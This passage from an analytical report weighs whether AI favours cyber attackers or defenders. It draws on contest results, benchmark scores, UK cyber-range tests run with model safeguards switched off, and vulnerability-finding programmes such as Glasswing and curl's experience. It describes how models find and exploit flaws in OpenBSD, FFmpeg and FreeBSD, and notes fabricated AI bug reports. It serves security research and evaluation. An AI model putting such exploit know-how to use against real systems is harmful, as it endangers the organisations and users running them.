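| Attackers' arrival, exploit rate, discovery and patching × 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 7 |

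Faster patching alone works very well while attackers multiply slowly, but it fails completely once they multiply faster than defenders discover flaws. At that point, if defenders discover slightly more flaws, they end up better off than before AI.

The example is less pessimistic than it first looks because it holds the exploit rate fixed. If AI also lets each attacker use a flaw and move on twice as fast, the average falls to 7. Doubling every rate, including the rate of new flaws, returns it to 34, because the same events then happen twice as fast. Cosandal and colleagues are right that equal improvement on both sides can change security, but whether the change favours attackers or defenders depends on which activities AI speeds up. In another version of their model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average always has a limit.

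They prove that the best way to divide a fixed budget between discovery and patching makes *δ* equal to *μ* − *γ*. This assumes that a unit of speed costs the same for both, which is doubtful if AI has made discovery much cheaper.

The two queueing models describe different periods, which is why their advice seems to conflict. Cosandal and colleagues model a steady state, in which flaws reach the repair team at the rate programmers create them, however quickly defenders search, so better discovery never overloads the team. Faghani includes the stock of old flaws that a new tool suddenly uncovers. During that shock, more discovery can make matters worse, but afterwards discovery may become the limiting factor.

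### Attackers first, defenders later

In the National Academies' forecast of early gains for attackers, the defenders' later advantage depends on sustained investment and coordination.

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest reasons for the same forecast. Many defensive tools work just as well for attack. Attackers can also use a program that finds flaws, and an agent that installs patches can install malicious software. Mistakes also do less harm to attackers, who can try again, while a defender's faulty patch may stop a hospital from working. Repairs are also slow to roll out, and the paper cites an average of 471 days for hospital systems.

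The argument from mistakes should weaken as AI becomes more reliable. The argument from slow rollout does not depend much on AI's abilities, since hospitals must still test updates and replace old equipment. In the longer run, Guo and colleagues expect defenders to benefit from early access to the best AI, automatically checked patches, and mathematical proofs that certain flaws are absent.

They also suggest that AI's randomness may lead attackers and defenders to different flaws in the same program, which would favour attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that attackers and defenders might instead find more of the same flaws with automated tools than without them. Both are guesses, and they matter most while defenders find only a small share of the flaws, because a defender who finds nearly all of them will also find the ones attackers find.

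### Reasons for a lasting advantage on either side

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is less confident that defenders will catch up. Its report *Tipping the Scales* (2025) accepts that AI has helped defenders on balance so far, but gives reasons this could change. One is the cost of running the most capable AI. If a thorough search costs $2,000 per program, a hospital with 1,000 programs needs $2 million to check them all, while an attacker can check five for $10,000.

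The example leaves out that a hospital writes few of its own programs. A product's maker can search it once for flaws on behalf of every customer, and Lohn counts this kind of sharing among the defenders' main advantages. The cost argument is much stronger for software that only one organisation uses, and for products whose makers have gone out of business.

CNAS also expects AI to carry out whole attacks without people. This matters because many organisations are safe today only because nobody has time to attack them. If breaking into a small dental practice takes $5,000 of skilled labour and yields $1,000, criminals leave it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the practice becomes a target even though its software hasn't changed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this argument about poorly defended organisations generally, and it is one of the more convincing reasons to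 expect harm. Models of a single program or company cannot show how the effects differ between well-defended and poorly defended organisations.

*Deception and Detection*, in *International Security*, argues instead that automation helps defenders more than attackers, because attacks require creative deception. That may be true of spies who have to stay hidden for months. It is less persuasive for mass attacks on unpatched machines, such as the Slammer worm, which spread without deceiving anyone.

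Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict, and asked how AI would affect each. He lists 44 effects, some favouring attackers and others defenders, and declines to give a single answer. If expert-level AI became widely available, for instance, small organisations could protect themselves as well as large companies do now, and might even become harder targets because they have less to attack. But replacing employees with AI could remove people who can keep a service running by hand when the computers fail.

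He is right to be cautious about cyber conflict as a whole, though a list of 44 effects doesn't show their relative size. For software flaws, knowing a few quantities would settle much of the disagreement.

### What one would have to measure

The first is the share of flaws that a search finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula suggests a way to estimate it without knowing the total number of flaws, *N*. Two independent searches that find *A* and *D* flaws should have *A* × *D*/*N* in common. If one team finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 appear in both sets, the program has about 100 flaws (40 × 50/20). If only one appears in both, it has about 2,000. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. If both searches tend to find the same easy flaws, this estimate of the total is too low, so the test should use different methods as well as repeated runs of the same AI.

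Defenders would also need to know what share of the flaws they find is fixed on users' machines before attackers can exploit them. Counts of finished patches do not show this, but records of time-to-exploit and remediation time provide direct evidence. In the extended formula, the critical value for this share is one half, although the exact threshold would change if one side were better at finding flaws than the other.

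In the queueing models, the important comparison is between the rate of new flaws and the capacity to repair them. A backlog of unrepaired flaws that rises and then falls would fit the forecast of a difficult transition followed by safer software. If the backlog keeps growing after the old flaws have run out, programmers and their AI assistants are creating flaws faster than anyone repairs them. It would be harder to estimate how fast attackers gather around a flaw, because victims see only some of the attacks.

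Measuring the effect on weak organisations requires separate figures for small and large targets. Healey and Tarang Jain have proposed a broader set of measures, which the security writer Bruce Schneier describes in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*. Healey and Jain sort existing industry statistics into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and look at trends instead of single values. Schneier says people ask him all the time whether attackers or defenders are winning, and he has only ever been able to give a "qualitative hand-wavy answer".

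## Tests of AI systems at attack and at defence

Researchers test AI systems by giving them code to repair or a network to break into and counting how often they succeed. These tests give faster answers than records of real attacks and repairs, which are also affected by many things besides AI. But how researchers define success can determine whether attackers or defenders seem to be ahead.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

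DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, including Log4j, and seven finalist teams built AI systems to find and patch them without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems worked on 54 million lines of code for about six days. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

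In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The organisers first announced 77 and 61 per cent for the final because they had counted 70 planted flaws, and Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* still has those figures. All these percentages combine the teams' results, so a company that used only one of the systems would probably find fewer flaws.

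DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. However, the slides from Trail of Bits define a task as any successful submission, such as a patch or a proof that a flaw exists, so one flaw could count several times. The teams spent $359,000 and found 72 different flaws, including 18 that nobody had planted. That is about $5,000 per flaw, patches included, which is within the range of bounties. A single team would have spent much less, since the seven teams often found the same flaws.

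The results also can't all be credited to AI. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tried a conventional fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks. Under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, so language models probably made the biggest difference in Java.

### How the points decided the ranking

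DARPA's rules favoured repair, awarding up to six points for a patch and up to two for proof that a flaw existed. Teams could also earn a point for correctly judging whether an automatic warning was valid. They could gain or lose up to seven points depending on how accurately they linked the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw. Late submissions earned less, and a team with many inaccurate submissions lost part of its score.

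| Team | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | −0.3 | 105.0 |

42-b3yond-6ug would have finished second instead of sixth if only proofs had counted. It lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. Without accuracy penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

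Team Atlanta would have won under any of these rules, but largely because its system kept running. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Rewarding reliability made sense because defenders need reliable tools, but the final scores are a poor guide to which method finds flaws best. They also cannot show whether AI is better at attack or defence, because nobody was trying to break in and a proof only had to make a program misbehave, for example by crashing it.

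### Twenty-three contests with AI on both sides

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested attack and defence together in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking legally. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to protect its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

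The 23 matches produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. The attacking agents got into the other machine in 13 attempts, or 28.3 per cent. Whether the defenders did better depends on the definition of a successful defence:

| What the defence must achieve | Successful defences | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at least one flaw | 54.3% (25 of 46) | 28.3% (13 of 46) |
| Patch a flaw and keep the service fully available | 23.9% (11) | 28.3% (13) |
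| Patch a flaw, keep the service available and let nobody in | 15.2% (7) | 28.3% (13) |
| Let nobody in, with or without a patch | 71.7% (33) | 28.3% (13) |

The first three rows are the paper's comparisons, and the last is derived from the attackers' 33 failures. Under the first rule, defenders win by a clear and statistically significant margin. But a defender who fixes one flaw may leave another open, or break the service during the repair. When the defender must also keep the service available, the two sides are about even. Attackers lead by 13 to 7 under the third rule, though this could be chance in such a small sample. Defenders look best under the last rule, partly because it counts every failed attack as a success for them, even when the attack failed for reasons other than the defence.

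None of these rules suits every purpose. A hospital places a high value on availability, while someone guarding secret files might willingly shut down a service to keep an intruder out. The contest's own rules gave points both for capturing secret files and for keeping services available. Of the 23 matches, 12 were draws, 3 were won through captured files, and 8 were won on availability points.

Balassone and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that AI favours attackers. This claim is too strong, because a study can fail to find a significant difference even when one side has an advantage. The two teams in each match also faced the same machine, so the 46 attempts provide less information than 46 independent ones would.

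Two of the researchers, including Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software that the teams used. This gives them a reason to conclude, as they do, that defenders urgently need such tools, but no obvious reason to favour attack or defence, because both sides used the software. The contests could not test their conclusion because no team defended its machine without the software.

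### Perfect scores on exploit tests

Newer models do far better at attack. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities, but 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. It scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, a harder test.

The model may have seen the older vulnerabilities in its training data, much as the coding agents in Wu and colleagues' tests reproduced flawed code from memory. The recent vulnerabilities may also be harder. Either way, 39 per cent is the more useful figure for judging how quickly attackers could exploit a flaw that has just become public.

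*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, also reports that the model earned perfect average scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and for simulated network attacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85 and 94 per cent respectively. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although it did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

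All these scores are for attack. None comes with a score for patching the same flaws, so they show how much attackers have gained but not whether defenders have gained as much.

### Simulated networks in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. A model must work through a range without human help, which is closer to a real intrusion than exploiting one flaw. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Another simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

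In August 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with the same computing budget, and the best single run reached 22. Letting models read and write ten times as much text got them up to 59 per cent further and required no extra skill from the people running them.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6. The newer version was also the first model to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

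The number of steps helps explain why success came so suddenly. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 90 per cent of the time would complete all 32 in only 3 per cent of attempts (0.9³²). It would need to get 96.3 per cent of steps right to succeed 3 times in 10, and 98.4 per cent to succeed 6 times in 10. Cutting mistakes by about half can therefore double the number of completed attacks. Real agents can retry failed steps, so these figures do not measure the models' actual performance, but the same effect probably made modest improvements look like a sudden leap.

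The AI Security Institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced that both models had solved the range in every completed run.

| Model | Zero Energy runs solved | Median cost of a solved run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
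| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had spent five months building the range and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

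GPT-5.6 Sol never solved this task, although it had solved 94 per cent of Irregular's network tasks. A high score on one set of tasks therefore doesn't guarantee success on another. The institute thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

The result has important limits. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released version. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if someone had already broken in. The range was therefore a better test of moving through a network than of getting into one. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

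Even so, the NCSC is right to take the result seriously. It warns in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. A successful run costs $168, so even the small dental practice could be worth attacking if its network is no harder to break into than this one.

### Between the test and a real network

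Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the institute could not tell whether the models would have evaded detection. Models seem to be improving more slowly at evading detection than at breaking in. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 per cent. A bank with a good security team might therefore stop an attack that worked on the range.

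The dental practice has no such team, so the range is quite realistic for it in this respect. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that organisations like it will probably spend more on security only after attacks have done them substantial damage, and that AI improvements to defence will help them only a little before then.

Defensive tests leave out old equipment. The projects in the AI Cyber Challenge came with source code and tools that could rebuild and test each program, usually within minutes. The owner of the old photo kiosk from the caption story probably has neither. If its maker has gone out of business, nobody may be left to write or deliver a patch.

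Even in well-maintained software, a patch can pass the program's tests and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proof of each of the 63 planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. One agent correctly patched 33 flaws and the other 31. Some of their other patches stopped the crash and passed the programs' own tests, but human reviewers found them incorrect. Using the model cost $341 in total, while checking the patches took two person-weeks.

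A correct patch protects a machine only after it is installed. Hospital systems take an average of 471 days to install a patch, according to a figure that Guo and colleagues cite. Teams in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge submitted patches after an average of 45 minutes, so an AI system that wrote them instantly would protect a hospital less than an hour sooner.

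## What AI has found and fixed in software already in use

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge knew where most of the flaws were because they had planted them. Nobody knows how many flaws software already in use has, and someone has to spend time on every report. AI companies began searching such software on a large scale in early 2026, and people have tracked what happened to the findings.

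### How a model searches for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic search software for flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and give the model a short paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a vulnerability. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that reads data from the internet may get a 5. The researchers then assign one file to each copy of the model, starting with the highest rated, so that hundreds of copies don't all find the same bug.

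A copy working on the caption library would read the code and find that it never checks the caption's length. To test whether this is a bug, the copy would make a photo with a 500-byte caption and open it with the library. If the library crashed, the copy would write a report and attach the photo as proof. Another copy would then read the report and assess whether the bug is real and important enough to pass on.

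A fuzzer would also find the caption flaw, probably within minutes, because some of its malformed photos would have long captions. It is much less likely to find flaws that need an unusual combination of conditions. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one in FFmpeg, which handles video for many apps and websites. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The largest number the table can hold is 65,535, which FFmpeg uses to mean "no slice". If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last slice is also number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats empty space beside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

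People had fuzzed FFmpeg for years without finding the bug, because ordinary video has only a few slices per frame and random changes almost never produce a frame with 65,536. Anyone who reads the code closely can see that the slice counter can go higher than the table allows.

AI searches for bugs still rely on tools that fuzzing made popular. For example, AddressSanitizer stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, which makes a model's false reports of memory-safety errors easier to catch. Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bugs found by the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. A missing password check is harder to confirm automatically, because the program doesn't crash when it lets in an unauthorized user.

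### From Big Sleep to Claude Mythos Preview

In November 2024, Google announced one of the first public successes. Big Sleep, an agent built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found a memory-safety error in SQLite, a database program on nearly every phone. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day it was reported, before it reached an official release. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).

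Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Its biggest improvement was in building exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model did so 181 times. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected defenders at first.

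The oldest flaw it had found by then had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. When data goes missing between two computers, the receiver tells the sender which ranges have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker can choose a start about two billion positions away, which makes OpenBSD's arithmetic overflow. That start then counts as both before the gap and after the newest data. OpenBSD deletes the only gap on its list, then crashes when it tries to attach a new gap to the deleted one.

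The flaw was in the code for nearly the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that AI searches found 15- and 20-year-old flaws in Firefox.

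| Software | Age of the flaw | Mistake | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years | Missing check on a number | Crash the machine remotely |
| Firefox | 20 years | Use of memory already given back | Possibly part of a larger attack |
| FreeBSD | 17 years | Buffer overflow | Take full control without logging in |
| FFmpeg | 16 years | Counter too large for its table | Crash the program, probably nothing worse |

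According to flyingpenguin's critical blog post, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, MIT fixed the FreeBSD flaw in its own version of the code in 2007, but FreeBSD adopted the unfixed code a year later. Flyingpenguin argues that the model merely retrieved the old fix from its training data. If so, the find is less impressive as reasoning, but it was still useful to FreeBSD's users, who had gone without the fix for 17 years.

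The flaws AI has found are of familiar kinds. About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records that Anthropic listed in November 2026 concern memory-safety errors, close to the 70 per cent that Microsoft reported in 2019. The figures are similar partly because Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory-safety errors, which are easy to confirm. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet that has more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he likewise wrote that AI tools find new instances of known kinds of error, and that none had yet reported a novel kind.

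The ages of these flaws are the most direct evidence yet that the weaknesses predate generative AI, since nobody could have used a language model to write OpenBSD's code in 1998. They are weaker evidence that such flaws were the main weakness, because companies publicise their oldest finds and a flaw that nobody noticed for 27 years probably did little harm in that time. Such a flaw becomes much more dangerous when anyone with $20,000 and the right model can find it.

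### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The partners used Mythos Preview to search their own code. Anthropic reported that after a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

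Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. In the encryption library wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, the model built an exploit that forges certificates. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 candidates in open-source projects. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that no one has yet checked. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these by reproducing each problem and reassessing its severity. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6 per cent) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical.

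Few candidates had been patched. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws. It explained that most reports were recent, that maintainers sometimes patch without announcing it, and that many maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
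|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled in less than six months. The 90-day deadlines for the reports from May had passed in August, so it was no longer too early to judge them. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them by November. The true upper limit may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its counts. Developers fixed more than 95 per cent of the flaws that Project Zero reported under its 90-day deadline, but Project Zero sent far fewer reports, and many went to companies with paid security staff.

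### Counting the same project differently

VulnCheck has followed Glasswing since its launch. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares Glasswing's 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls this a "staggering failure".

The 217 fixes are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings it has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's 629 include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a patch. The ledger may mark a fix only after the details become public, which would explain much of the gap. VulnCheck saw 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and November. In roughly the same period, the dashboard's count rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) noted for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

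Dividing fixes by all 37,966 candidates is also misleading, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. About 12 per cent of the reported flaws have a known patch, which is still a poor result.

Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead treats the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited. Garrity points out that, by September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for the danger of waiting.

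VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and knew of attacks that used two of them. One was an SQL injection in the publishing program Ghost. But CVE counts depend heavily on how projects file their bugs. Mozilla put 316 Firefox bugs, including 271 that Mythos Preview had found, under three CVEs. The low number of attacks is also hard to interpret, because attackers may have no use for most of the flaws credited to Anthropic, or the patches may have come in time.

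The criticism of Claude's severity ratings is stronger. Garrity found that, among the findings in the ledger rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude much more closely, giving exactly the same rating to 89 per cent of 198 early reports. The maintainers' ratings are probably more useful, because maintainers know how people use their software.

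Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the May data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, which lets anyone check, once the details are published, that they have not been altered. Until then, readers cannot tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real or serious, so Schneier's objection still applies to most of the ledger.

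In a reply to VulnCheck, Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own products and quietly fixes it, the ledger does not record the fix. These private fixes may well outnumber the public ones, but outsiders cannot count them.

### Firefox

Mozilla's results are easier to check than those of most partners because Firefox's code and security notices are public. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total includes the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

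Mozilla had tried searching for bugs with older models such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. Newer models could build and run tests, so Mozilla's system could discard suspected bugs that it failed to reproduce. Mozilla built the system on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, then added steps such as removing duplicates, deciding which bugs were urgent and tracking each fix until its release. More than 100 people contributed code. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," wrote Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

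Earlier security work also blocked some of the model's attacks. Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. Researchers had sometimes escaped it by tampering with objects that the browser's more powerful parts relied on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable instead of fixing each escape separately. Its logs later showed that the model had tried this route many times and failed.

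Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity based on symptoms, such as a use-after-free error, and usually doesn't try to build an exploit. A flaw with this rating is not necessarily enough to take over the browser, and an attacker would generally need to combine several. This broad definition makes the count larger, but it also lets engineers start on a fix without first arguing about how dangerous the bug is.

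### curl

curl is in far more devices than Firefox, but it has a much smaller team. In September 2025 it received three or four security reports a week, and seven experienced maintainers assessed them, wrote Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Some AI-generated reports were pure invention. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, shows one in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash never happened. In early 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reports because of this flood.

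The reports then became accurate. By May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in less than a year. A first scan with Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work curl's team agreed with only one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he considers modern AI tools much better than older code analysers.

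Other tools kept finding flaws that Mythos missed. In August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. According to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, the security company AISLE sent him 29 reports within days, which led to six CVEs. Fort works for AISLE, but Stenberg also credits the company with more curl CVEs than any other group or person.

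People who use the same tool often find the same flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because of such duplicate reports. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's guess that automated tools lead attackers and defenders to more of the same flaws. Even so, a program may still have flaws when one model finds none.

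In October curl published 24 CVEs with a single release. That month Stenberg spent most of a week on new reports, which were arriving at about ten a day (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). All the key maintainers felt overloaded, and the project decided that people should report flaws of low and medium severity in public (Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). More people can now help to assess and repair these flaws. But attackers can read about a minor flaw before a patch exists, and the team may occasionally misjudge which flaws are minor.

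Then curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings straight to projects without human review. It had delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities by email on 5 November, wrote Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
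| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) identified a real problem, but only five (11 per cent) identified a vulnerability, so the scanner's accuracy depends on whether other bugs count as correct findings. The wrong report was the most worrying, because its proposed patch would have created the flaw it warned about. curl is an unusually hard target after so many searches, and its team has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. A project that nobody has scanned before would probably get more serious findings.

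### What makes repair fast or slow

Assessing a bug report usually takes longer than writing the patch. According to Stenberg, assessment takes hours to days, and better reports take longer because the team cannot dismiss them at a glance. By 18 November, less than two weeks after the email from OSS Scanner, curl's developers had dealt with all but 11 of the reported bugs. This took time they would have spent on other work.

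Anthropic faces the same bottleneck as a finder of vulnerabilities. It says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it is still limited by how fast people can validate findings. OSS Scanner avoids that limit by passing validation to maintainers who volunteer for it. This suits projects with time to spare, but most projects probably have less time than Anthropic.

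Companies that search their own code have fewer of these problems. They decide what counts as urgent, they can move paid staff to repairs, and they don't have to negotiate with an outside finder. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security, which helps companies search and repair their own code, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic does not give their severity, so the figure may include many trivial ones.

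Volunteer maintainers, by contrast, are receiving many more reports. Poireault reports that OpenSSL's security team went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. AI companies have offered help, including $12.5 million in grants that the Atlantic Council describes as meant for sorting and fixing the new findings. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces another $35 million in credits for using Claude, which can help projects that want to automate repairs but can't be used to pay maintainers' salaries.

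### Automatic repair

AI can also write patches. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. CodeMender tests each patch and uses a second model to look for unwanted changes, and a person reviews the result before it goes to the project. OpenAI's Codex Security also tests suspected flaws and proposes patches. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a process in which the model prepares a patch for each confirmed flaw and a person must approve it.

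Curl's experience suggests that human approval is still necessary. A few of OSS Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Automatic repair therefore saves some of the quicker work, but maintainers still have to do much of the slower work of deciding whether a change is correct and worth making.

CodeMender's work on libwebp, a widely used image library, may save more effort in the long run. Google DeepMind used the agent to add annotations that make the compiler insert length checks into the existing C code. Attackers used a buffer overflow in this library to break into iPhones in 2023. With the checks in place, the program would have stopped instead of letting them in. One such change can make many undiscovered flaws harmless without anyone having to find and report each one.

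### Rewriting old code

A more drastic remedy is to have AI translate a whole program into a memory-safe language. In autumn 2026, two groups published versions of curl that agents had rewritten in Rust. One group's agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, at a reported cost of $8,600. This supports Jen Easterly's hope that AI will make it affordable to replace old code, at least for a program with thousands of tests that the agents can use to check their work.

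In the same three weeks, curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and the copy contains none of those fixes. Someone would have to maintain the copy for years, and curl's users would have to switch to it.

The benefit of rewriting software in a memory-safe language also varies between programs. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's team had confirmed in 2026 by November, Stenberg thinks a language such as Rust would have prevented 14, or 17 per cent. A rewrite could prevent far more in Chromium, where memory-safety errors make up about 70 per cent of serious flaws, but there is vastly more code to rewrite. Programs written in a memory-safe language can still contain some memory-safety errors, such as the one Mythos Preview found in a program that runs virtual machines.

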